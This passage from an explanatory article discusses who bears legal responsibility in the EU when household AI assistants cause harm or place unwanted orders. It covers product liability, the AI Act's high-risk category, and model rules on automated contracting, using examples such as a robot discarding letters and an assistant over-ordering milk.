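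Companies sometimes try to move the risk to the user. An earlier Google policy required a second verification before a voice command could unlock a door. Chrome Unboxed reported that developers could let users switch this off after a warning, and it considered the developer and Google free of responsibility once a user agreed. Under the new directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A court can reduce the compensation if the person's own carelessness contributed to the damage, but not merely because a burglar exploited a defect in the lock.

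The owner may also be liable for the loss. If the letters belonged to her sister and the owner didn't look before telling the robot to clear everything, her sister may have a claim against her under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about careless use of AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The EU's AI Act doesn't tell designers how long a household robot should keep a box of letters before throwing it out. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which people must be able to oversee, override and stop. Most household assistants aren't in that class, although one that works as a safety component of certain regulated products may be. Software that dispatches ambulances is high-risk under the Act, but a speaker doesn't become high-risk merely because it calls an ambulance. The Act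 also prohibits some practices that could occur in any home, such as exploiting a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Chandra and Navneet complain that the Act sets out broad principles without practical design patterns for household AI.

### When the assistant signs the contract

A different body of law applies if the system buys too much milk. The European Law Institute, an independent association that drafts proposals for legal reform, has published the non-binding *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025). Its proposals start from the principle that an assistant's actions count as those of the consumer who uses it, so the consumer is normally bound by the order but keeps the protection of consumer law. They also cover conflicts of interest, such as when an assistant that seems to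 shop for its owner earns more from recommending one brand.

Holding the owner to the order is reasonable in ordinary cases, because no shop would sell to an assistant if customers could disown every purchase they regretted. It is less reasonable if the assistant orders forty litres for a couple who usually drink two. Under the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a text that countries can adopt, a seller cannot rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. The shop might notice that an order for forty litres was a mistake, but it would have no reason to question an order for four, even if the couple were leaving on holiday that evening.

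Existing consumer law gives the couple only limited help. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not if the goods spoil quickly. Under the law, buyers should also know what they are agreeing to when they order. In 2019 a Munich court ruled against Amazon's Dash Button, a small device that reordered a household product when pressed, because it didn't show customers the product and price at the moment of ordering. With an assistant that reorders by itself, the customer doesn't even press a button. A spending limit and a message before each order would protect them better than arguing with the shop afterwards, and the message would give them time to say they are going away.
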